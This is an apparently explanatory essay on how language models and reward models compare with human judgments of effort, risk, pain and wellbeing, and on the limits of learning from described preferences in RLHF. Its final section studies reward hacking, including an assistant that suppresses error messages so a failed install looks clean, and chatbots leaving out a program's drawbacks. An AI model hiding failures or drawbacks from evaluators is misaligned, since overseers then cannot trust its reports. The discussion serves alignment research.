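A model can also be told exactly how much effort people made and still judge it differently than people would. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, described an imaginary game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Their prompts gave the weight of the box and each contestant's strength, effort and force, where force is strength multiplied by effort. The researchers asked three OpenAI models how much blame, credit or bonus money each contestant should receive, and compared the answers with people's answers in earlier experiments.

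Suppose one contestant has a strength of 5 and uses 60% of it, while the other has a strength of 10 and uses 30%. Both produce a force of 3. In cases like this, people gave more credit to the weaker contestant, who tried harder. The models gave the two about equal credit. When both contestants made the same effort, people treated them alike, but the models usually favored the stronger one.

When people assigned blame or credit, they also seemed to consider what would have happened if a contestant had put in a different amount of effort. In one example, the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. The first uses 20% of their strength and the second 60%, so their combined force is 1 + 3 = 4, and they fail. They would have succeeded if the first had used at least 40% or the second at least 80%.

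To turn this into a score, the researchers considered every higher level of effort, in steps of one percentage point, and calculated the share of those levels that would have been enough. The share is about 76% for the first contestant and 53% for the second, so the first could more easily have prevented the failure and deserves more blame. Averaging this score with one based on actual effort gave predictions that correlated with people's judgments of responsibility at 0.90 or more. For bonuses, actual effort alone gave a correlation of 0.97 or more. Force was the best overall predictor of the models' answers.

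The models' answers sometimes correlated highly with people's anyway:

| Judgment | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame after a failure | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Credit after a success | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Bonus after a failure | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bonus after a success | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

These correlations can be high because contestants who try harder often also produce more force. A manager who used such a model to assign bonuses might not notice the difference between effort and force until a weak employee who worked very hard received too small a bonus.

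The experiment is sometimes relevant to claims about bodies, but it does not show that models fail to understand exertion. Effort was a percentage in the prompt, and the human participants did not lift anything either. The models and the participants differed in how much weight they gave to effort, which is a moral judgment. Xiang and colleagues suggest that internet text may emphasize results over effort, or that the models may be worse at considering what could have happened. The three models are old by 2026 standards.

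### How risky the public thinks something is

People make different kinds of judgments about danger. A climber may agree that climbing is risky, decide to go anyway, and then freeze halfway up the cliff. Text could convey the general opinion that climbing is risky without conveying how much risk this climber will accept or what she will do on the cliff.

Text seems to record general opinion about danger well. In *Predicting Risk Perception* (2019), Sudeep Bhatia used word vectors to accurately predict people's ratings of many sources of risk, including risks that had not been used to fit the method.

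Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, did a larger test with average ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. They fitted a regression to some of the ratings and used it to predict the others, and compared several kinds of information:

| Information used | Share of variance explained |
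|---|---|
| Word vectors from text (GloVe) | 71.9% |
| Word vectors from people's free associations | 74.9% |
| Both kinds of word vectors | 79.4% |
| People's ratings of nine qualities of each risk | 81.8% |
| The nine ratings and the free associations | 91.0% |

The first result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, from vectors trained without images or sensor readings. This is strong evidence that text contains much of what determines public opinion about risk. But the regression needed human ratings to identify the relevant patterns in the vectors, so a chatbot might not give equally good answers if asked.

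The nine qualities included how fatal a risk is, how much dread it causes and whether people can control it. People rated these qualities while thinking about the same risks, so it is unsurprising that the ratings predicted better than word vectors. People also supplied the free associations, the words that came to mind after a cue word, and these added information that the nine ratings lacked.

Text may work so well here partly because public opinion about risk is closely tied to emotion. A set of word properties, such as how pleasant, frightening, common or concrete a word is, shared 64.5% of its variance with the risk ratings. Text conveys most of these properties well. Public opinion about risk also changes slowly. When psychologists repeated a 1978 survey almost 40 years later, Americans ranked the risks in practically the same order, so even old writing can be a good guide to current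 opinion.

An average risk rating for *swimming* covers both lifeguards and people who cannot swim, so it would be a poor basis for advising either group, no matter how accurately a model predicted it.

### How much risk a person accepts

Thinking that an activity is risky is different from being unwilling to do it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) measures both by asking a model how risky an activity is, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how likely the model would be to do it. The activities come from DOSPERT, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's willingness to take social, financial, ethical, recreational, and health and safety risks.

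Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave the willingness questions to 54 models and to human volunteers. They excluded models that gave incoherent or incompetent answers and people who failed checks of attention or comprehension, which left 29 models and 547 people. They also offered both groups choices between small lotteries and certain payments, and asked which of two pieces of advice they preferred, one usually bolder than the other. In each row of this table, higher averages mean more willingness to take risks:

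| Test | Models' average | People's average | Models' standard deviation | People's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, 1 to 7 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Preference for bolder advice, −2 to 2 | −1.35 | −0.45 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Small lotteries, −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.018 | −0.041 | 0.016 | 0.159 |

The models varied much less than people on all three tests. The lottery result is the least informative because models often treated the lotteries as arithmetic problems and chose the option with the higher expected value. In the advice test, people judged replies to their own dilemmas while models judged replies to other people's, so the comparison is not quite equal.

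Noise may explain some of the difference on the questionnaire, but probably not all of it. The researchers averaged each model's ten answers to every question, while each person answered only once. To explain the whole difference, noise would have to account for more than four fifths of the variance in people's scores. A better reason for caution is that the 29 models came from only six companies, and models from the same company often gave similar answers.

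The models still differed considerably on particular physical risks. When asked about whitewater rafting at high water, xAI's Grok 4.20 chose 6 out of 7, Claude Opus 5 chose 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 1. Gemini's explanation was that rafting requires physical skill and experience it does not have, while Grok's was that it has an adventurous personality.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 100 people on simulated tasks. Participants steered a drone through wind, decided how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). Recording both the rating and the decision separates people who underestimate a danger from people who recognize and accept it. If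 two participants rate the danger at 60, but one chooses a level 2 decision and the other a level 4 decision, the second is more willing to take risks.

For each participant, the researchers fitted a curve *E*(*x*) that gives the expected decision when the perceived danger is *x*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then averaged it over all levels of danger:

$$\text{risk attitude}=\int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

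The models fell within a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. Part of this difference arises because there were only six models. If risk attitudes follow a bell curve, six randomly chosen people would typically cover only about half the range of 100 people. Five of the models also kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

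Sun and colleagues think the range is narrow because the later training of chatbots averages over many people's feedback. This is plausible, but unlike Cheung's team, who studied moral biases, they did not compare versions of a model with and without that training.

Both studies measured the models' own choices, not their predictions of other people's. A model that always gives cautious answers may still be able to predict that some people love skydiving, just as a model that always gives the majority's moral verdict may be able to predict that many people disagree. The narrow range is a problem when models stand in for a varied group of people, but it is weak evidence that text lacks information about how much risk people accept.

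### Caution in the situation

Nobody was in physical danger in either study; participants in Sun's experiment could crash only a simulated drone. People's answers to such questions may also poorly predict what they do in danger. In the study by Fish and colleagues, people's questionnaire scores explained only 1.7% of the variance in how much they preferred bolder advice, even though both tests used written descriptions. People also respond differently to odds they read about than to odds they learn from experience.

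In a dangerous situation, people have to consider their own bodies as well as the hazard. *Guiding locomotion in complex, dynamic environments* explains that someone with a larger body has to travel farther, and in less time, to pass safely in front of a moving obstacle. It represents body size by

$$k=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{W}{E}$$

where *W* is the width of the body and *E* is the height of the eyes above the ground. Someone who is 45 centimeters wide, with eyes at 160 centimeters, has a *k* of 0.14. If she carries a box 80 centimeters wide and counts it as part of her width, *k* rises to 0.25. She then needs a larger gap in traffic to cross the same street, and the weight of the box will probably slow her down too.

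People can make this adjustment without putting it into words, so writing may contain little about it. But climbers, drivers and accident investigators have written a lot about what frightened people and what went wrong. A model could learn from these accounts that a wet step is more dangerous than a dry one, or that people grip the handrail more tightly after a fall. It would probably have more trouble predicting how slowly Ana's father will go down a particular wet staircase with a sore knee.

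The ratings given by the patients who had never felt pain are some reason to expect this pattern. They judged familiar injuries much as other people did, but gave lower pain ratings when they watched accidents such as falls. But they were rating pain, and they could have recognized that a fall was dangerous without knowing how much it would hurt.

So the claim that models fail at judging danger in the moment is largely an inference. The inference is strong when the description leaves out the person's body, because no reader could reliably recover that information, but it is much weaker when the description includes the knee, the wet step and the missing handrail. Researchers could test this by recording how fast people of different ages and abilities walk down real stairs in a safety harness, and how afraid they feel. They could then ask a model to predict each person's speed and fear from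 written descriptions of the stairs, with and without details about the person.

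## How people's judgments differ between description and experience

A model that perfectly predicted what people choose after reading about their options would also reproduce their mistakes about those options. Suppose a man reads an apartment listing, decides that the stairs will be good exercise, and takes the apartment, but regrets it within a week because the stairs hurt his knee. A model could correctly predict his choice without predicting that he would regret it.

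### Choosing and feeling

Economists use the word *utility* for how good an outcome is for someone, but *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings the word has had. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, so researchers infer it from what she chooses. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels at the time.

Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

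A described preference reveals decision utility. Ratings people give during an experience are the most direct evidence of experienced utility. Ratings they give afterward measure remembered utility, which can differ from how the experience felt.

To evaluate a whole experience, Kahneman and colleagues add up its moments. If *u*(*t*) is how good or bad the experience feels at time *t*, with pain counting as negative, the total utility of an experience of length *T* is

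$$U=\int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

Under this formula, an hour of steady pain is twice as bad as half an hour. The formula assumes that a stretch of time counts the same whatever comes before or after it, and that the order of the moments doesn't matter. Mitrouchev (2023) argues in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* that both assumptions raise philosophical problems.

Some evidence suggests that people reject these assumptions too. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study in which people compared two patients who each died after a month in intensive care, and decided how much shorter the better-treated patient's life could be before the two lives were equally good. For a single improvement in care, such as less pain or more say in treatment decisions, the median answer was more than seven months. Adding up moments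 would give that answer only if the improvement was worth more than seven ordinary healthy months, which is hard to believe of more say in treatment decisions.

### Remembering pain

People can misjudge even an experience they have just had. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. They reported their discomfort throughout both trials on a dial from 0 to 14. Their discomfort averaged about 8.4 after 60 seconds in each trial and fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds, which were still unpleasant.

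The researchers then asked the students which trial they would rather repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one. This choice did not minimize pain, because the longer trial included all the pain of the short one plus more. Most of the students said, wrongly, that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, so they did not seem to be choosing it for a better memory or as a test of endurance.

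The researchers' explanation is that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end:

$$\text{remembered pain}\approx\frac{\text{peak}+\text{end}}{2}$$

Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, average discomfort was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 at the end of the long trial. If we treat 8.5 as the peak, the formula gives 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Seventeen of these students chose the long trial. The other 11 students felt little or no improvement, so the formula gives nearly the same value for both trials, and these students split almost evenly between the two.

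When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial. Kahneman and colleagues found similar effects with unpleasant sounds and with colonoscopies. In a randomized experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients, leaving the instrument in place for about a minute longer, with milder discomfort, improved patients' ratings of the whole procedure. All of this work comes from overlapping groups of researchers, and Kahneman and colleagues caution that the studies covered only short episodes in which people were passive.

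Written descriptions can reproduce this mistake or prevent it. In an earlier experiment, Varey and Kahneman showed people discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. But Kahneman and colleagues report that when people directly compare written records of a long and a short trial, they almost always prefer the short one.

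A model trained on such direct comparisons would learn to prefer less pain, while a model trained on separate ratings, or on choices from memory, would learn the students' mistake. Most written accounts of pain are also from memory. In one group of colonoscopy patients, the procedure lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but its length had no significant effect on how bad they later said it was. A model would probably learn more from their accounts about the worst moment than about how long the pain lasted.

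### Rare outcomes

People also choose differently when they learn about risks from a description and when they learn about them from experience. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested this with 100 students and six pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see a sample outcome, before choosing one to play for real money. Each gamble in the left column has a slightly higher average payoff than its alternative, and the percentages are the shares of students who chose it:

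| Higher average payoff | Alternative | After reading | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Losing 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Losing 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
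| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while students who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. In the first row, for example, the rare outcome is winning nothing, which put off the students who read the odds much more than those who sampled.

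Much of the difference arises because people take small samples. The median student clicked only 15 times per pair. For the 10% chance of winning 32, the median was seven clicks, which leaves a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the prize. Of the 25 students who sampled that gamble, 18 never saw it. Across all six pairs, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain the gap between description and experience. According to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the gap is due to sampling error. On that view, students in the two groups may weigh what they know in the same way, but the samplers have seen a misleading selection of outcomes. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain.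 Either way, a model trained on the choices of people who read the odds would poorly predict the choices of people who learned them by trial and error.

Experience doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. Averaged over the six pairs, readers chose the gamble with the higher payoff 51% of the time and samplers 41% of the time, though other gambles could easily reverse that order.

Text contains both statistical descriptions and accounts of personal experience. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 in 14,000 children. Parents may read that number, while a doctor who has vaccinated many children may never have seen a seizure. A model could learn from the statistic and from thousands of families' accounts, which together cover rare events that few individuals see. But a parent whose child had a seizure is probably much more likely to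 write about it than one whose child had a sore arm, so the accounts may make seizures seem more common than they are.

### Judging one bodily state from another

People often read about food when they are full and about pain when they are comfortable. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) distinguishes projection, the assumption that one's future wants will resemble one's present ones, from mistakes about how intense a feeling will be or how long it will last. George Loewenstein, a behavioral economist, has argued that projection leads people to mispredict what they will choose when they are in pain, hungry or craving a drug. Loewenstein and Ubel write that people in the "heat of the moment" often do things they had not intended and soon regret.

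What people want changes with the state of their bodies, for good biological reasons. Kahneman and colleagues note that salt tastes better to people who are short of sodium, and that eating normally stops being pleasant or becomes unpleasant if someone continues after she is full. A woman who reads tomorrow's cafeteria menu right after dinner may sincerely prefer the salad to the cake, then choose the cake when she arrives hungry. A model that correctly predicted her preference from the menu would then be wrong about what she chose at lunch.

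If she regrets the cake, however, her choice from the menu may have been the better guide to what she wanted overall. A model trained on people's plans and their accounts of breaking them could learn to predict each choice, as long as the text includes how hungry they were. It would still need some other basis for deciding which choice to respect.

### Illness imagined and lived

Healthy people tend to think that living with an illness is worse than patients report. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, patients on dialysis for kidney failure rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

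Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, examined this gap by recording people's moods in daily life. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, the computers beeped at random times, and participants rated how pleasant their mood had been just before each beep, from −2 to 2. Afterward, everyone read the same description of life on dialysis and estimated the mood they would have in that situation.

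| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate for a typical week, at the end of the study | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for life without ever having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The recorded moods of dialysis patients and healthy people did not differ significantly. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.23 points, so any real difference was probably small. But healthy people expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on average, and their estimate was more than a full point below the moods patients recorded.

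The written description was apparently fair, since patients' estimates for the person described (0.63) were almost the same as for their own typical week (0.61). It therefore does not seem to have caused the error. Healthy readers had the relevant facts but did not realize how well people adapt. A model trained to reproduce their ratings would repeat the error even if it described dialysis accurately.

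Patients also misjudged what their lives would be like if they had never been ill. They predicted an average of 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people recorded. Someone who has had an experience is therefore a good source on that experience, but not necessarily on life without it.

One objection is that patients may use the scale differently, as people may do when they rate pain. A mood that a patient calls "very pleasant" might be only "slightly pleasant" to someone in good health. Riis and colleagues could not rule this out, but Loewenstein and Ubel describe a later test with people who had diabetes or the lung disease emphysema. Patients and non-patients rated the illness and 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The two groups generally used the scale in the same way, but patients ranked their own illness as less severe relative to the other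 circumstances than non-patients did, which a habit of giving high numbers cannot explain.

A more serious dispute is whether mood is the right measure. Loewenstein and Ubel report that people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, had moods similar to other people's. Yet when asked to imagine having ten years to live, they said they would give up a median of 18 months to have normal bowel function. In another experiment, healthy people who thought about how they had adapted to past events gave higher estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputation. However, the exercise did not significantly change how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid these conditions.

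People may reasonably want to keep abilities whose loss would not make them miserable. So although the public's low ratings of illness predict patients' moods poorly, they may partly reflect a preference that patients share. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither choices nor feelings alone are enough to judge how well off people are.

### Reports from people who have been there

If readers' imaginations mislead them, they may do better to rely on someone who has had the experience. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes an experiment that Daniel Gilbert's team published in 2009, in which 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it, using either the man's profile and photograph or a report of how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him.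 Predictions based on the other woman's report had half the error of those based on the profile and photograph.

In the other experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal their personality type. Half read descriptions of the three possible types, and half learned only how another student had felt after being assigned the least flattering one. The researchers then assigned everyone that type. Students who knew only about the other student's reaction predicted their own feelings with 63% less error than students who had read the descriptions.

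Three quarters of the women wrongly thought that the profile and photograph would have given them a better prediction of their date. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that both groups still preferred the profile and photograph for their next date.

The dating experiment was small, and every woman saw both kinds of information before she met the man. If reading another woman's report influenced how much she enjoyed the date, predictions based on that report would look more accurate than they should.

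Similar results for illness make the general finding more convincing. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) presents five studies in which people predicted how a health condition would affect their happiness. Other people's reports improved the predictions, but participants gave these reports too little weight, especially when they also had a description of the condition. Healthy people who read about a dialysis patient's needles and strict diet might therefore pay too little attention to her remark that most days are fine.

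Gilbert told Harvard Magazine that the other person's experience must be recent, because people are poor at remembering how happy they were. The two people's tastes must also be reasonably similar. The TasteBench tasters rarely agreed, so one stranger's verdict on a plant-based burger would be of little use, but the average of a hundred verdicts would be better. Text often contains many such verdicts, so a model may be able to learn from them what a person imagining the burger would miss.

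### Inferring a rating from a comment

To use such reports, a model has to infer how good an experience was from what someone wrote about it. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) tested this with comments from about 10,000 baseball fans who had attended games of five Major League teams. The fans rated their day from 0 to 10 and then explained the rating in writing. GPT-4.1 predicted each rating from the explanation alone.

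Two thirds (67%) of the model's predictions were within one point of the fans' ratings, but those ratings were so high that answering 9 every time would have been within one point for 65% of them. The correlation of 0.82 is better evidence that the model could distinguish good days from bad ones. It probably overstates how well a model would do with ordinary writing, because the survey had just asked fans to explain their ratings. Some included a score in their explanations, such as "11/10 amazing experience". The researchers work for the company whose platform they used for the test.

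The model's predictions were about one point too low on average. The shortfall was largest, at 1.6 points, for fans who gave a 7 or 8. One fan who gave a 10 wrote that everything was great but complained about paying $40 for parking, and the model predicted 5. Another wrote "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2", and the model predicted 2.

Hong and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because comments and ratings measure different things. Fans write about whatever stood out, which is often a problem, but their ratings also reflect things they don't mention, such as a comfortable seat or years of loyalty. The model may also give too much weight to negative words or rarely predict ratings at the ends of the scale, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Adjusting the predictions with a straight line fitted to the fans' ratings would remove the average shortfall but still leave a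 typical error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for giving every fan the average rating.

ChatGPT made the opposite mistake with Torrico's brownies, perhaps because writing about food is mostly positive. If so, a correction that works for comments about baseball games could worsen predictions from restaurant reviews.

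## What reward models learn from described preferences

The people whose choices shape a chatbot have usually only read its answers, unlike a baseball fan who comments on a game after attending it. If a user asks for an exercise program, a rater compares two programs on a screen and picks one without trying either.

### From picks to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or sometimes another model, picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many of these picks. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

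The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which also ranked foods in TasteBench. It gives the probability that a reader prefers B to A as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(B \succ A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

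To find the scores, developers minimize a loss that is large when the reward model considered the reader's actual pick unlikely:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\text{picked})-r(\text{rejected}))}}$$

A pick adds 0.11 to the loss if the reward model gave it a 90% chance, and 2.30 if the model gave it a 10% chance.

### Why more comparisons do not remove the error

Someone who reads about an exercise program has to guess what doing it would be like. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe such a guess as an average over the possibilities. If *v*(*s*) is how good experience *s* would be, and *b*(*s* | *d*) is how likely the reader thinks it is after reading description *d*, her estimate is

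$$\hat v(d)=\sum_s b(s\mid d)\,v(s)$$

Suppose she picks according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these estimates as the scores. If a share *p* of readers pick B and the reward model predicts a share *q*, the average loss on that pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the best-fitting reward model predicts exactly the share of readers who pick B. Its scores must then satisfy

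$$r(B)-r(A)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\hat v(B)-\hat v(A)$$

This equation doesn't include what happens to people who do A or B, so the reward model has learned the readers' estimates. Lang and colleagues proved more generally that, in tasks with many steps, the process favors whatever looks best to the evaluator, even with unlimited comparisons. They consider their assumption about how people choose to be optimistic, since real choices are less orderly.

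Suppose program A has a benefit of 6 and program B has a benefit of 7, but soreness and fatigue subtract 1 from A and 4 from B. A's net value is then 5 and B's is 3. The descriptions include the benefits but not the soreness and fatigue, and readers assume these subtract 2 from each program. They therefore value A at 4 and B at 5, and from this one-point lead the reward model learns a 73% preference for B. Among people who had done both programs, B would trail by two points, and only about 12% would prefer it.

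More readers would not help. With *n* comparisons, the typical random error in the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 4.4 percentage points for 100 comparisons and 0.44 for 10,000. But the share being estimated is still 73%, which is 61 points away from 12%.

The error arises because readers misjudge the discomfort of the two programs by different amounts. If both programs had a discomfort of 4 and readers still assumed 2, they would overvalue both by two points, and the difference between the scores would be correct. Readers can therefore be quite wrong about how much exercise hurts in general without causing the reward model to rank the programs incorrectly.

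Fitting the readers' picks pushes a reward model to predict their mistake, even if it starts with better information about the harm than they have. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, which may have learned from thousands of complaints that programs like B wreck people's knees. But predicting a 12% preference for B when 73% of readers pick it would raise the average loss on this pair from 0.58 to 1.59. Some of the earlier knowledge might survive if there were few comparisons, but each additional one would make it less likely to affect the score.

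Developers might try to correct for what readers cannot see. Lang and colleagues considered the ideal case, in which developers know exactly what each reader believes. Even then, developers may not be able to learn everything a reader values from her picks. Suppose a reader thinks a program is equally likely to leave her sore or comfortable. Her picks depend only on the average value of the two outcomes, so values of 2 and 8 would fit them as well as 5 and 5, and developers couldn't tell how much she minds being sore. In four small simulations with an artificial evaluator, taking the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best behavior in three, though the researchers attributed one of these to luck. The standard method failed in all four.

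Additional comparisons bring slowly diminishing gains even when the labels are right by definition. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved in a simplified setting that the improvement from training cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

where σ measures how much the possible answers differ in quality, *K* limits how far the trained model may move from the original, *M* is the number of comparisons and ρ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If *K* is not the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm and so raises the possible gain by only about 41%. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern closely. Quality here means quality according to whoever made the picks. A developer who wants a reward model to account for sore knees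 gets nothing toward that from the extra comparisons if none of the readers could judge the soreness.

### How optimization favors hidden costs

A reward model that only had to choose between A and B would sometimes recommend a program two points worse than the alternative. A chatbot trained on its scores can also invent new programs. Suppose each step up in intensity adds one point of benefit, while the bodily cost grows with the square of the intensity. A and B are the first two programs in this series:

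| Program | Benefit | Bodily cost | Actual value | Score if readers assume a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 | −1 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 16 | −7 | 7 |

The score rises by one point at each step, while the actual value falls faster and faster. A chatbot trained to maximize the score would recommend D, the worst of the four. Real readers would probably notice that D looks punishing and assume it carries a greater burden. But as long as the burden they assume rises by less than a point per step, the most punishing program still gets the highest score.

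Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the general form of this problem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and an AI system is scored on only some of them. They proved that if the system settles on a final state, every unscored attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. For example, if a system designing an exercise program is scored only on fitness, it can keep raising its score by trading comfort for fitness until no comfort is left.

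The lowest level may be no worse than mild boredom. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the loss can become arbitrarily large roughly when gains in some attributes cannot keep making up for ever greater losses in another. Bodies seem to fit this condition fairly well, since no realistic gain in fitness makes up for a ruined knee.

Their model assumes that the score ignores some attributes completely. Readers who assume every program costs the same would make the score ignore cost, but most readers would have at least a rough idea of the cost. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) that the philosopher Neth made a similar criticism that year, arguing that a simplified score could depend on every attribute and still be worth studying.

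Cross and colleagues' own results suggest that a rough idea may not be enough. In one example, a railroad junction has two switches and so four possible settings. The AI system gives three of the settings the same values people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With enough optimization, it will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues also proved that whenever people consider no outcome perfect, a single wrong value can be enough to produce the worst result. This shows that such an error is possible, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

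They recommend designs that limit optimization, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring share of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Picking at random from the top-scoring half of the table, C and D, would give an average value of −4, which is better than D's −7 but still much worse than A. Limiting optimization reduces the damage from a bad score but doesn't correct the score.

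Experiments have found the same general pattern. According to Aouad and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2023) used one reward model in place of human raters and trained a second one on its picks. When they optimized for the second model's scores, the first model's scores rose at first, then fell as optimization continued. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this overoptimization also occurs when developers train the chatbot directly on the picks, without a separate reward model, or use scores only to select among finished answers.

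The chatbot writes the descriptions as well as choosing the programs, so it can also raise its score by leaving out a program's drawbacks. In an example by Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the evaluator doesn't suspect this, a failed installation with a clean log looks better than one with visible errors, so training favors suppressing the messages. A fitness chatbot could similarly learn to call a program "challenging" instead of mentioning that it leaves most people unable to climb stairs the next day.

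Evaluators can also be too suspicious, in which case a system may spend effort on looking good that it should have spent on the task. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to prove how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that when training on what evaluators see leads a system away from the best behavior, the system always makes its work look better to evaluators than it is, takes effort away from the task to impress them, or both.

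### One score for many bodies

So far, the example has treated everyone's body as the same. Suppose now that everyone has done both programs, so that nobody has to guess. For 80% of them, B is one point better than A. The other 20% have bad knees, and for them B is 14 points worse. On average, B is worse by two points:

$$0.8\times 1-0.2\times 14=-2$$

But 73% of the people with healthy knees pick B, and practically nobody with bad knees does. B gets 58% of all picks, so the reward model gives it the higher score. A pick from someone who would be in pain for a month counts the same as a pick from someone who slightly prefers more variety.

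Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the condition of a rater's knees. They proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled choices ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by essentially its average chance of beating the others.

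One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some of the others may never find out how they could afford college.

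A better way of fitting the picks cannot solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the context stays hidden, even unlimited comparisons do not always determine which option has the highest average value. A pick shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. If people always picked the option that was better for them, the picks would be the same whether B was two or 14 points worse for people with bad knees.

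Averaging is harmless when the hidden differences affect every option in the same random way, because the pooled scores then usually rank the options by their average value. Raters' passing moods might come close to meeting this condition. Physical differences between raters usually don't, because a bad knee makes squats much worse but hardly affects swimming.

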